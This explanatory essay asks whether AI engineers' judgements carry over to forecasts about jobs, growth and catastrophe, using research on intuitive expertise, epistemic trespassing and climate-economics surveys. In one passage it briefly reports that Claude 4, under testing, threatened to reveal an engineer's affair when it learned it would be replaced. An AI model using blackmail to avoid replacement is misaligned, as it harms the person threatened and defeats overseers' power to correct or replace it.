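# Do engineers' judgements about AI risk hold for whole economies and organisations?

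## What does it mean for an engineer's judgement about AI to carry over?

People who research and build artificial intelligence (AI) systems often make public forecasts about jobs, economic growth, political institutions and human survival. Many of the economists, sociologists and historians who study those subjects expect something quite different. The two groups disagree partly about AI itself, and partly about whether knowing how a system works, and having watched it improve while working on it, makes someone a better judge of what happens once millions of people use it.

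Two forecasts illustrate the gap. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrased Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, as warning in May 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, estimated in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* that AI would raise total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) by no more than 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.1 percentage points a year if spread evenly.

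The two numbers do not contradict each other, because unemployment and productivity are different quantities. But Amodei has also talked about growth, and Acemoglu about jobs. Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which the economy grows at 10% a year while a fifth of people have no job. Acemoglu, in an interview for TIME's *The Case for a “Wait-and-See” Approach to AI*, expected no massive effect on the number of jobs within about five years. They disagree by a lot, though neither claims certainty. Amodei said "could", and Acemoglu told an interviewer that "these are just guesses" when discussing a related estimate that AI would affect about 5% of jobs, according to Business Today's *Don't be taken by the hype* (2025).

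An AI specialist is a person who researches or builds AI systems. Amodei is one, having been vice-president of research at OpenAI before he started Anthropic, but Acemoglu is not. An AI specialist's judgement carries over if the knowledge that makes them reliable about AI systems also makes them more reliable than other people about the effects of those systems. Being right once is not enough, because a person can be right about unemployment for reasons unrelated to understanding neural networks.

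### Four links from a system to its effects

Amodei's warning is a sequence of claims. As Axios laid it out, AI companies keep improving their models until the models match or beat people at more and more tasks. Business leaders see the savings, stop opening new positions and then replace the staff they have. Unemployment rises and wealth concentrates. Amodei's final worry is political. He thinks democracy depends on ordinary people having leverage because they create economic value, and he fears what follows if they lose it.

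It helps to split a claim about AI's social effects into four steps, because any step could fail even if the earlier ones hold. The steps are capability, adoption, adjustment and catastrophe.

Capability is what an AI system can do when tested, whether or not anyone uses it for that purpose. Adoption is an organisation's decision to put the system to work, and diffusion is the wider spread of a technology into use across firms and households. Adoption may have an organisational effect, which is a change in how a firm, laboratory or agency performs or fails, rather than in how one task gets done. Adjustment is what follows, as prices move, workers change jobs and rivals respond. An economy-wide effect is the resulting change in totals such as output, employment, wages or inequality. Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human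 control. Surveys word this risk differently, which can affect the answers a good deal.

The chain simplifies in at least one respect, because later links can feed back into capability. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, separates the dispute about automating innovation from the one about automating ordinary work. If AI systems start to do research, including research on AI, their adoption inside a few laboratories changes what the next system can do, and an estimate that assumes fixed capability quickly goes out of date.

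### A model that drafts contracts

Suppose a company releases a language model that drafts commercial contracts. How good are the drafts?

OpenAI's GPT-4 passed the bar exam, the licensing test for American lawyers, but that does not show whether it can draft for a client, which is a different job. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025) comes closer to testing legal work. It is a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, that measures whether models can detect and explain contradictions in contracts. The paper concludes that the models tested wrote fluently but lacked the consistency that high-stakes legal practice requires. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (2025) compared models with human experts at drafting consumer complaints. Evaluators found Claude strong on the formal requirements and praised the human drafts for "strategic framing".

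Newer models have replaced the ones in both studies, so the scores are weak evidence of what a model can do today. But testing a model on legal work still takes the same knowledge. Somebody has to know enough law to recognise a contradiction that would matter in a dispute, or a clause that is correct but bad for the client. It also takes enough knowledge of language models to tell a real weakness from an error caused by how the tester phrased the request. The builder's most plausible advantage is in guessing how much better next year's model will be.

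Even if a model passes every such test, whether anyone uses it depends on things the tests leave out. *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) begins with regulation. American rules against the unauthorised practice of law forbid people without a licence to apply legal knowledge to someone's particular circumstances, and it is unclear how these rules treat an AI system. This uncertainty has led to legal disputes for LegalZoom, a company that automates routine legal paperwork, and the disputes had little to do with how well its software filled in forms. After customers sued in Missouri in 2011, the company agreed to compensate them and change its business model. The North Carolina State Bar won a judgment in 2015 that imposed conditions on it, and a plaintiff in New Jersey brought a class action in 2024.

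Law firms have their own reasons to hesitate. A firm that bills by the hour earns less when drafting takes fewer hours, unless it finds other work to bill. Staff also need time to learn the tool and rearrange their work around it, and Curl and colleagues say this is why better models have not yet produced more reliable legal products. More generally, Acemoglu told Fortune (2026) that automation raises productivity only where the machine is significantly cheaper or better than the person, and that the cost of integrating it can cancel out a small advantage. To judge this link, a person needs to know about professional regulation, liability, and how law firms make money.

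Adopting AI can also change the firm in ways that testing the drafts would not reveal. Aneesh Raman, a LinkedIn executive cited by Axios, warned that AI is breaking "the bottom rungs of the career ladder", including the document review from which first-year associates used to learn. If he is right, the firm might do every task better, finishing each contract faster, and still become worse at its job because ten years later it has fewer senior lawyers who can spot a bad contract.

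Faster legal work may not get a client a better result if the other side's lawyer has the same model. Curl and colleagues distinguish the inputs of legal work (hours, talent, tools) from its outputs (contracts, motions, briefs) and its outcomes, such as the closed deal or protected right that the client wants. The value of much legal work is relative, because it depends on having a better lawyer than the opponent. In a made-up case, each side spends ten hours on a merger agreement, and the model halves the time per clause. If each side responds by writing and checking twice as many clauses, both still spend ten hours. The contract is twice as long, and the client pays the same as before even though each clause costs half as much to draft.

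Curl and colleagues offer a historical parallel in discovery, the stage of an American lawsuit at which the parties must hand over relevant documents. Digital search made documents easier to review, but it also came with far more documents to demand and to hide things in. Among Fortune 200 companies, average litigation costs in larger cases rose from $66 million per company in 2000 to $115 million in 2008. The parallel is only suggestive, because the evidence on discovery is thin and, as they concede, does not support firm causal claims. They also exempt work that has no opponent, such as estate planning, where cheaper drafting could mean a cheaper will.

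Estimating the economy-wide effect from there takes several more steps. Cheaper contracts might attract small businesses that never hired a lawyer before, so that total legal work grows. Lawyers who lose work might move into other jobs, at higher or lower pay, and clients who do save money will spend it on something. Estimating the combined effect requires economics, and enough knowledge of law to tell which contracts are contests. Even a very accurate measurement of drafting quality would leave most of these questions unanswered.

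It is hard to see how a contract-drafting model could contribute to a catastrophe on its own. A faulty clause copied into thousands of agreements could bankrupt companies and overload the courts for years, but that would fall far short of mass death or permanent loss of human control. Amodei's disaster scenario requires many such systems, across most office work, and a political breakdown that nobody manages to reverse. Judging that scenario requires knowing how democracies fail and recover, which few people in AI or economics have studied.

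Technical knowledge matters again for other routes to catastrophe. Axios reported that when Anthropic tested Claude 4, it gave the model access to emails suggesting that an engineer would soon replace it and was having an affair, and the model threatened to reveal the affair. Whether such behaviour would persist in a more capable system, and whether its operators could stop it, are in good part engineering questions. The builder's knowledge therefore matters a great deal for capability, much less for how opposing lawyers affect each other's bills, and a great deal again for some catastrophes but hardly at all for others.

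### What "AI expertise" can mean

People use "AI expertise" to mean at least three kinds of knowledge. Some experts design and train models, and know what went into them. Others measure systems, as the creators of contract benchmarks do, which takes skill in testing and usually in the subject being tested. Still others study who uses the systems, what they use them for, and what changes as a result.

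One person can have more than one of these. Justin Curl, who led the work on legal services, is a law student with a degree in computer science. But they can also be split between people at the same company. In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay that drew on 18 months of the company's economic research and found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. He did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) contrasts this with Amodei's warnings. However, McCrory saw weaker hiring of young workers in the most affected occupations, and the two men agree that this group is the most vulnerable.

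Both work for the same company and know the same models, so secret technical information is unlikely to explain much of the difference between their views. The difference may have more to do with the evidence each looks at. McCrory reports that no occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue has all of its tasks handled by Claude. This finding is about use, and Claude may or may not be capable of the remaining tasks. Anthropic has also published research that found its AI "theoretically capable" of the tasks in law, finance, management and other office work, in the words of Angelo (2026), in *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*. Both findings can be true, but a reader who mistakes the finding about capability for one about use may expect mass unemployment soon.

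Amodei's own statements support this. In May 2026, according to Lichtenberg, he argued that if AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10%, which grows to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. In June he suggested that significant, lasting job loss might be an intrinsic property of the technology. He probably learned nothing about the models in those few weeks that would explain the change. The two statements differ on how the job market would adjust, and his knowledge of the models does not seem to have settled that question even for him.

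### Two simple answers

One common view is that the people who build AI know best. Amodei told Axios that the producers of the technology have "a duty and an obligation to be honest about what is coming." A good argument for this view is that builders see systems before the public does and have watched earlier doubts about capability prove wrong. Outsiders often reason from models that are already old. Acemoglu, an economist, made a judgement about capability when he told TIME that the AI of the day could not replace financial analysts or paralegals. In an essay two years after his original estimate, he acknowledged that models had improved faster than he and other experts expected, but he kept the estimate because few applications were easy to adopt, according to a summary by Inc. Russia.

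The view gets stronger as AI systems become more capable. If a future model can handle compliance paperwork, retrain staff and redesign a firm's procedures, it can deal with the obstacles to its own adoption, and the person who best understands the model can plausibly claim to understand those obstacles too. AI Frontiers notes that AI, unlike electricity or steam, might speed up its own adoption.

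The opposite view is that building a machine teaches nothing about societies. The forum post *Against Conflating Expertise* compares the AI developer to a master printing-press mechanic in Gutenberg's time, who would have had no special insight into what printing would do to Europe. The best-known advocate of a similar view is an AI builder himself, Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. He told people in response to Amodei's job forecast, "Don’t listen to him, Sam, Yoshua, Geoff, or me on this topic." He meant Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. LeCun wanted people to listen to economists who have spent their careers on the subject, as Business Today's *‘Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing...’* (2026) reported.

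LeCun also complains that chief executives have a vested interest in making their products sound powerful. This objection concerns motive, so it would apply even to an executive with perfect knowledge of labour markets. But Amodei has proposed a tax on AI companies' revenue that he says is against his own economic interest, and LeCun is himself executive chairman of an AI company, AMI Labs. LeCun also does not quite follow his own advice to listen to economists. He told Axios (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age*, that AI will not eliminate 20% of jobs, which is a labour-market forecast. Following that advice would not yield a single answer either, since the economist Anton Korinek has published scenarios in which output grows by as much as 18% a year.

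As for the printing-press mechanic, a commenter under the forum post asked for other cases where outsiders had foreseen an invention's consequences better than its inventors. The reply cited the internet and nuclear weapons, and noted that the novelist Wilkie Collins had anticipated mutually assured destruction. One correct novelist is too little evidence that outsiders predict better, since we would also need to count the novelists who were wrong and the physicists who were right.

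Showing that AI builders' judgement carries over requires dated forecasts about adoption, employment or disasters, not just about models. Builders must have done better on these forecasts than economists and other outsiders who answered the same questions. The evidence would be stronger if the builders closest to the newest systems also beat their more distant colleagues, because that would link the accuracy to technical knowledge rather than general cleverness. Cases in which outsiders got the social effects wrong because they had underrated the technology would also help.

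The case against relying on engineers' judgement would require evidence that people who build AI models were repeatedly right about the models but wrong about the consequences, or that they judged the consequences no better than educated people who have never trained a model. LeCun's version would also require evidence that economists judge the consequences well, and it is quite possible that both groups do badly.

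A single outcome will be weak evidence of whether an engineer's judgement carries over to the economy. If American unemployment is still around 4% in May 2030, that could be because the models stopped improving, because firms did not adopt them, or because displaced workers found other jobs. In the first case, the engineer would have been wrong about his own field rather than overreaching beyond it. If unemployment reaches 15% because of a banking crisis, Amodei's figure will have been right, but not for the reasons he gave. A warning that something "could" happen, with no probability attached, is hard to prove wrong.

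Warnings can also change the outcomes they predict. Amodei told Axios that the first step is to warn people so that governments and workers can prepare. Acemoglu, on the other side of the debate, told TIME that AI is not like the weather, because managers, technology companies, unions and governments partly choose its effects. If a government acts on a forecast of mass unemployment and the unemployment never comes, the forecast may have been wrong, or the government's response may have prevented the unemployment. We would need to know what the forecaster expected to happen if nobody acted on the warning to tell which.

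## When does expertise in one field make someone a good judge in another?

An experienced fire commander may sense that a house is about to collapse, but an equally experienced stockbroker cannot sense which share will rise, though he may feel just as sure. Intelligence and experience don't explain this difference, and whatever does is relevant to whether an AI specialist who is right about models will also be right about jobs.

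In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists from rival schools, tried to explain in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* why some experts' intuitions are more reliable than others'. They had expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Klein had studied fire commanders, who usually think of one course of action, imagine how it would play out, and carry it out if it seems to work. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt he could tell how well each would do in combat. The training school's statistics showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing, but he still felt just as strongly that he understood each candidate.

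Kahneman and Klein settled on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular, with cues that reliably predict what happens next. The expert also needs enough practice to learn those cues, with quick, clear feedback on their judgements. A regular environment can still be uncertain. Good poker players, for example, lose many hands, but their skill shows over time.

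### Training a model and forecasting unemployment

Training a language model meets both conditions fairly well. Engineers can track the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next piece of text, and an engineer who has chosen a bad setting may see the loss jump within the hour. Engineers also run many small experiments before paying for a large one. After some years of this, a good engineer may be able to tell from a loss curve that something is wrong before she can say what. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could detect infections in newborn babies before blood tests did, but who at first could not explain how.

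The conditions hold less well for the largest models, because a laboratory trains few of them. They hold even less well for rare behaviour, such as the blackmail threat Anthropic saw when testing Claude 4, because such behaviour may not appear until somebody designs a situation that triggers it.

Economists who forecast unemployment five years ahead have few chances to learn how good their forecasts are. The American government publishes an unemployment rate every month, so an economist who forecasts next month's rate can check twelve forecasts a year. One who forecasts five years ahead can check only six non-overlapping forecasts in a thirty-year career. Even those six are hard to learn from, since a recession or a pandemic may have changed the rate for reasons the forecaster never considered. If the forecast concerns a new technology, perhaps none of the six involved anything similar.

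People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who had hunches about which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so his hunches came true. An executive who forecasts job losses could be misled in a similar but milder way. If employers stop hiring juniors because they hear that AI will soon do junior work, the forecast comes true and the executive concludes that he understands labour markets.

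The best-known evidence that society is hard to forecast comes from Philip Tetlock's fifteen-year study of experts, published in 2005. He collected long-term forecasts of strategic and economic events from highly educated, experienced people and compared them with what happened. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers. They blame the environment rather than the experts, arguing that large-scale history is so complex that long-term forecasting of it "is simply impossible". As an example, they ask what the twentieth century would have looked like if Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been born girls, and whether anyone could know.

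"Impossible" is too strong a word for this evidence. The experts were only as accurate as newspaper readers, so their training added nothing to their accuracy, but another method might have succeeded. Kahneman and Klein themselves accept that simple statistical rules can beat people where the regularities are weak, because a rule applies the same weights every time.

If career students of politics forecast no better than newspaper readers, as Tetlock found, an AI builder who predicts the decline of democracy has neither a special claim to be believed nor a special handicap. LeCun's advice to listen to economists rather than builders about jobs only helps if economists' training improves their forecasts of jobs, and Tetlock's result is a reason to check whether it does.

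### Good at one task and asked about another

Kahneman and Klein think most professionals are skilled at some parts of their work and not at others, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may judge well whether a firm will prosper but have no skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced, even though the two questions sound similar.

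An AI specialist who has been right for years about what the next model will do has had plenty of feedback on those predictions. His success can make him more confident when an interviewer asks about employment, a subject on which he has had no feedback.

People are poor at telling their own skilled hunches from their unskilled ones, so an engineer's confidence doesn't show which kind he has. According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often reflects how well the pieces of a story fit together, and people can become very confident from a little flimsy evidence that all points the same way. A detailed scenario of AI replacing office workers could be persuasive for this reason, and so could a tidy economic model in which hardly anything changes.

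Klein found that engineers, weather forecasters and logistics specialists usually resist requests to judge matters outside their competence. He and Kahneman connect this restraint with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. AI engineers have standard methods and clear feedback when they train models. But a public forecast about 2030 has no standard method, and nobody can check it until then, when a mistake will probably have little effect on the forecaster's reputation.

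### Questions that need two fields

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2018), in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses "epistemic trespassing" to describe experts passing judgement in a field where they lack the relevant evidence or the skills to interpret it. He starts from dramatic cases, such as that of Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and later told the public that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers ran studies and found that the doses did not work as he claimed, Pauling accused them of fraud.

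He thinks the less obvious cases are more common and possibly more dangerous. They involve what he calls hybridized questions, which draw on evidence or skills from more than one field. What caused the mass extinction that ended the Cretaceous period, for example, is a question for palaeontologists, geologists, climatologists and oceanographers. "Will AI raise unemployment?" is a hybridized question too. The answer depends on what AI systems will be able to do and on how employers, customers and workers respond, so an engineer or an economist working alone would miss part of it.

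Ballantyne argues that experts who realise they lack the other field's evidence or skills have a reason to lower their confidence unless they have a good defence, and he examines three possible defences.

Nobody can sensibly claim that the study of labour markets has no bearing on unemployment, or that AI research has none on what AI will do. Experts in one of these fields therefore have no grounds to dismiss the other as having nothing to offer, as most scientists would dismiss astrology.

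An expert's own evidence might also settle the question. Some AI builders could argue that a machine that does everything a worker can do, at a lower price, makes the details of labour economics irrelevant. But the claim that workers would then find no other work is a claim about economics. Ballantyne also points out that conclusive evidence tends to end a debate, so anyone who believes they have it should be able to explain why the debate continues. Builders could answer that economists are reasoning from old AI models, but they would still need to show that seeing the new ones would change the economists' minds.

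Ballantyne expects the most common defence to be that skills carry over, and sometimes they do. In a 1941 repeat of a 1908 experiment, boys fired BB guns at an underwater target after the experimenters had taught half of them how water bends light. When the experimenters moved the target to a new depth, the boys who had been taught this needed fewer shots to hit it. In another study, professional historians and high-school students tried to explain the Battle of Lexington from conflicting documents. Specialists in American history did best, but historians of other subjects still beat the students.

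The historians' training helped them even outside their own period, which is encouraging for the AI specialist, but they were still doing their usual work of reading historical documents. Psychologists find much less evidence of transfer between tasks that differ more. Brazilian children who did sums correctly while selling food in the street could not do similar ones on paper at school. People also apply familiar methods to problems they don't fit. When researchers told pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats and asked how old the captain was, about three-quarters gave a number. One boy said he had answered 36 because you add in problems like this.

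Experts on both sides of the AI debate could do their arithmetic correctly and still go wrong by using a familiar method where it doesn't apply. An engineer who has seen test scores rise steadily may assume that job losses will follow a similar trend. An economist may fit AI into a model built for earlier machines because that is the model economists have.

Ballantyne would accept an expert's judgement in a second field if the expert had a track record there, just as a classical pianist who claims to play jazz can show it by playing some. Good reason to think that the two fields share a deep structure would also help. Otherwise, the expert can learn the second field properly, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did with the neuroscience of free will. The expert can also make only a conditional claim, which Ballantyne counts as staying within one's own field. For example, an economist can say how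 much unemployment would rise if AI could do half of all office tasks by 2030 without claiming to know whether AI will be able to do them.

Governments want to know what will happen. If experts on each side keep to their own field and give only a conditional forecast, somebody else has to combine the forecasts.

Ballantyne suspects that we have to trespass into other fields to answer most important questions, and he recommends doing it with a colleague from the other field who can say whether an answer sounds right. The blog post *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?* reads him too harshly, as telling people to stay in their own fields. It also asks who gets to draw the boundaries, which is a fair question for AI, where people dispute who counts as an expert.

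Levy and Varley are more permissive in *Mind the guardrails*, because they think trespassers (people who judge questions outside their own field) have the necessary skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow. But they also require trespassers to have a good sense of whom to defer to and how. By deference they mean taking the other field's opinions, and the shape of its debates, very seriously. On this view, a machine-learning researcher could defensibly disagree with labour economists about AI, provided he knew what they had argued about automation and why.

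### Enough knowledge to hold a conversation

An expert can only benefit from a colleague in another field if the two can understand each other. In 2002, the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans called the skill this takes interactional expertise, which is enough to discuss a field's work intelligently with the people who do it. They distinguished it from contributory expertise, which is enough to add to the work. They had sociologists like themselves in mind, who may spend years among physicists and learn to follow their arguments without ever being able to run their experiments.

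Collins and Evans's main example is from Cumbria in north-west England, where radioactive fallout landed on the hills after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. Government scientists had to decide what to do about the sheep there, but they were reluctant to take advice from the farmers, who knew a great deal about how their sheep grazed and how rainwater moved across the hills. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts without certificates, and they argue that combining the two groups' knowledge required only one side to learn the other's language. The scientists could have learned enough about hill farming to ask the right questions.

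Fortunately, economists and the people who build language models can draw on each other's knowledge without training a model or earning a doctorate in economics themselves. But someone on one side has to learn enough about the other field to ask good questions and recognise a bad answer. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, is well placed to do this because he can ask the people who build Claude what it can do and look at data on how customers use it.

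Collins and Evans say that scientists who have not done that work have nothing special to offer on technical questions outside their specialism and belong with the general public. By that standard, an AI researcher's opinion on unemployment deserves the same weight as any other well-read citizen's.

"Referred expertise" lets a physicist manage a large project in a branch of physics not her own, because she knows from experience what contributing to a science involves. An AI executive might claim similar expertise about AI adoption because he has watched his own company reorganise around its models. That experience is useful, but employees of an AI laboratory are unusually keen on AI and can fix the tool when it breaks. A hospital or an insurance company would be a better guide to how other employers adopt AI.

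The same reasoning applies when outsiders judge engineers' work. In December 1984 American officials deliberately crashed an unmanned Boeing 720 to test a fuel additive meant to reduce fires. Television viewers saw the plane burn, and newspapers called the additive a failure. Specialists saw that the crash was harsher than planned, that a steel pylon had entered an engine, and that some passengers could have escaped the fire. Someone who watches an AI system fail at a simple puzzle, or succeed at a hard one, and draws a conclusion about AI in general may be making the same mistake as the newspapers. Economists who judge current models' abilities after trying them a few times are open to the same criticism.

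### Confidence and distance

People close to a technology often know about problems that its admirers never hear about. In *The Certainty Trough*, MacKenzie (1998) argues that confidence in a technology does not simply grow with knowledge of it. In his study of nuclear missile guidance, people closely involved in producing knowledge about the missiles' accuracy were often less sure of that accuracy than people who relied on the knowledge second-hand. Opponents of the missiles were the most doubtful, including the presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, who wanted more money for bombers. The trough is the low uncertainty among committed users, which lies between the fairly high uncertainty of people closest to the technology and the even higher uncertainty of people alienated from it.

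The trough suggests discounting the confidence of people one step away from the work, such as a consultant who sells AI to companies or an investor who has read an AI laboratory's announcements. The head of an AI laboratory is harder to place, because they may know the models' faults but also have to sell the models.

Distance also depends on the subject. An AI researcher is close to the models but one step removed from labour statistics, and may quote a study of AI and productivity without knowing which of its assumptions economists would dispute. An economist may take a table of exposure ratings, which estimate how much of each job's work an AI system could speed up or do, and treat it as settled. Whoever made the table probably trusts it less. Each is then a committed user of the other's results and may be at the bottom of the trough.

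MacKenzie's curve is a schematic summary of several pieces of research, and it does not fit every case. Myanna Lahsen interviewed and observed climate modellers and the atmospheric scientists who worked with them. She found it hard to separate the models' producers from their users, since many groups each built a part. Modellers were also sometimes less able than certain users to identify their own models' shortcomings, so working closely on a system does not always make people doubt it. If AI follows the same pattern, some of the best judges of an AI model's weaknesses will be people who use it heavily and did not build it.

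### Two professions and a warming planet

The closest parallel to the dispute about AI is climate change, where natural scientists understand the hazard and economists understand how people adjust to hazards. Both groups were asked the same question in the early 1990s.

The economist William Nordhaus (1994), in *Expert opinion on climate change*, interviewed 19 social and natural scientists about how much damage warming might do to the economy. He called both the range of answers and the gap between disciplines enormous. The gap was widest between mainstream economists and natural scientists, with the natural scientists more pessimistic. The sample was small, with only a few people from some disciplines, so one unusually pessimistic natural scientist could move that group's average a long way.

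The damage that warming does to an economy is a clear example of a hybridized question, because estimating it takes both natural science and economics. The natural scientists could picture an ice sheet collapsing, but most had never studied how farmers switch crops or how capital moves to safer places. The economists had the opposite problem. The two groups may also have meant different things by damage. *Climate Change Policy* notes that there is little agreement on how to put a dollar value on lost lives, species or ecosystems, so two experts who expected the same floods could still give very different figures for the cost.

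The natural scientists may have been nearer the truth, as economists have since moved towards their view. The Institute for Policy Integrity, at New York University's law school, surveyed economists who had published on climate change in leading journals since 1994. According to Sustainable Brands' *Economists Say Climate Impacts Will Be Worse Than Previously Believed*, they expected far more damage on average than earlier surveys had found, including a loss of roughly 10% of world output in one warming scenario. About two in five thought warming was already hurting the world economy. A later survey, *Gauging economic consensus on climate change*, drew 738 replies and found economists more alarmed than five years before.

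The change in economists' views favours the people who understood the hazard, but not decisively. It is a change of opinion rather than a measurement of damage, and most of the warming in dispute has not happened yet. The later surveys also asked economists who had chosen to write about climate change, and they may worry about it more than their colleagues do.

The economist Robert Pindyck distrusted the standard economic models of climate change, so he asked experts how likely they thought various outcomes were, including a loss of 20% or more of GDP, and how far emissions would have to fall to prevent an extreme outcome. From their answers he calculated an average cost of $200 or more per tonne emitted. When he removed the outliers and concentrated on experts who were very confident in their answers, the average fell to between $80 and $100, still well above the figure the American government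 was using. If Kahneman and Klein are right about confidence, the experts' confidence is a poor reason to prefer the lower estimate.

Some critics accuse the early climate economists of making judgements clearly outside their field. Keen (2020), in *The appallingly bad neoclassical economics of climate change*, objects that they assumed about 90% of economic output would escape harm because it takes place indoors. He also says that surveys weakened scientists' extreme warnings by combining them with economists' optimism.

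*Economists' erroneous estimates of damages from climate change* (2021) also criticises how economists treat tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system changes abruptly. Economists' estimates typically assume that none will occur before 2100. Nordhaus cited a scientific paper to support leaving them out, but that paper warned that several could occur within the century. If the charge is fair, Nordhaus had evidence from the other field and misread it, which is one of the forms of trespassing that Ballantyne describes. These are harsh accusations from opponents, however, and misreading one paper would not show that the natural scientists had judged economic adaptation correctly.

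Nuclear waste is another, weaker parallel. Barke and Jenkins-Smith examined scientists' views of its risks in 1993 and found that a scientist's field helped predict how dangerous they thought the waste was. The scientists may have known different facts, or people with different attitudes to risk may have gone into different fields. Nobody can yet say which of them judged the danger best, because the waste has to stay contained for thousands of years. Forecasts of human extinction are also hard to check, and if extinction happened, no one would be left to check them.

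### Are the economists trespassing too?

A strong reply in defence of the AI builders is that if expertise requires regularity and feedback, nobody is an expert on what advanced AI will do to an economy, because it has not happened before. On this view, economists who forecast a small effect are guessing about a technology they don't understand, in conditions no economist has observed.

Much of the reply is correct. To estimate AI's effect on productivity, Acemoglu had to judge which tasks AI could do profitably, and he was the outsider on that part of the question.

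He could answer that Kahneman and Klein were writing about hunches, whereas his estimate was a calculation. But they also list what a formula needs before it can replace human judgement. The outcome has to be measurable, as productivity and unemployment are. There also has to be a body of similar cases, and conditions must be unlikely to change in a way that makes the formula obsolete. Steam, electricity and computers are only a few cases, and the two sides disagree about whether AI is similar to them, which an economist's equations can't settle even if they are right about every past technology.

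But the reply also weakens the builders' own case, because if nobody has had the feedback, they haven't either. The sensible response is for both sides to be less certain. A builder who uses the argument against an economist's forecast of a small effect has to accept it against his own forecast of mass unemployment.

Economists have also had feedback on some parts of the question, because they have seen many times what happens when a factory closes, wages rise or a recession hits a town. This has given them experience of how workers and employers behave, which AI builders mostly lack, though not experience of advanced AI. How useful that experience is depends on whether people keep behaving the same way once machines can do much more.

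One of Kahneman and Klein's examples comes close to the economist's situation. A fire commander with decades of experience faces a burning skyscraper in which the heat shielding around the steel supports has been damaged, which he has never seen before. He still knows more about fire than anyone else there, but his sense of how long he has before the building falls comes from buildings with intact shielding. He needs someone who knows about the steel to tell him how this building differs from the others, though that person would be unwise to take over the firefighting.

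## How far apart are AI specialists and economists on growth and jobs?

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists fourteen forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Ten of them are 1.5 points or less. The lowest is Acemoglu's, and the highest comes from a model by Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Adding 30 points to a growth rate of 2% would cut the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to two and a half. AI Frontiers puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

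Cunningham also made a chart that sorts forecasters into "AI Insiders" and "Economists and Institutionalists". According to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026), nearly all the economists on it expect AI to add less than 3% a year to growth, while nearly all the insiders expect much more, possibly up to 30%.

These numbers are not directly comparable because some are for total factor productivity, some for output per worker and some for total output, and a few cover Europe rather than the United States. For instance, the Bank for International Settlements assumed that AI would add 1.5 points a year to productivity growth and calculated that the economy would then be almost 30% larger after ten years. Cunningham lists that increase as 2.5 points a year.

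The low forecasts are also not independent of each other. Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI could affect, about 20%, by the share of those that firms could profitably automate within ten years, 23%, and concluded that AI would change only 4.6% of all tasks. The European forecasts from the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund follow his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his 23%. If the 23% is too low, several forecasts are too low. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same kind of formula but interpreted the evidence for its inputs differently, and got 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's figure.

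Some of the high forecasts are scenarios rather than predictions. Korinek and a fellow economist, Donghyun Suh, got 18 points a year by assuming that machines will be able to do all human work within twenty years. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch's model, has said he does not expect American growth to average 30% a year over the next decade, although the model produces that figure under some reasonable settings. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Epoch AI's researchers find it hard to justify high confidence that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. Comparing an economist's best guess with a technologist's hypothetical scenario makes the two professions look further apart than they are.

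### The same questions for everyone

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 professionals at AI companies, 25 researchers on AI policy, 38 superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the American public. Most results combine the industry and policy groups as "AI experts", so nearly half of these experts work at think tanks and similar organisations, and many of those may never have trained a model.

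Respondents gave unconditional forecasts for 2030 and 2050, meaning what they expect to happen. They also gave conditional forecasts, which assume that AI reaches a particular level by 2030, and estimated how likely each level was.

In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant that writes literature reviews as well as a good doctoral student and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all the programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance programmer and paralegal, writes books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and negotiates their contracts, and its robots can help in any home or factory.

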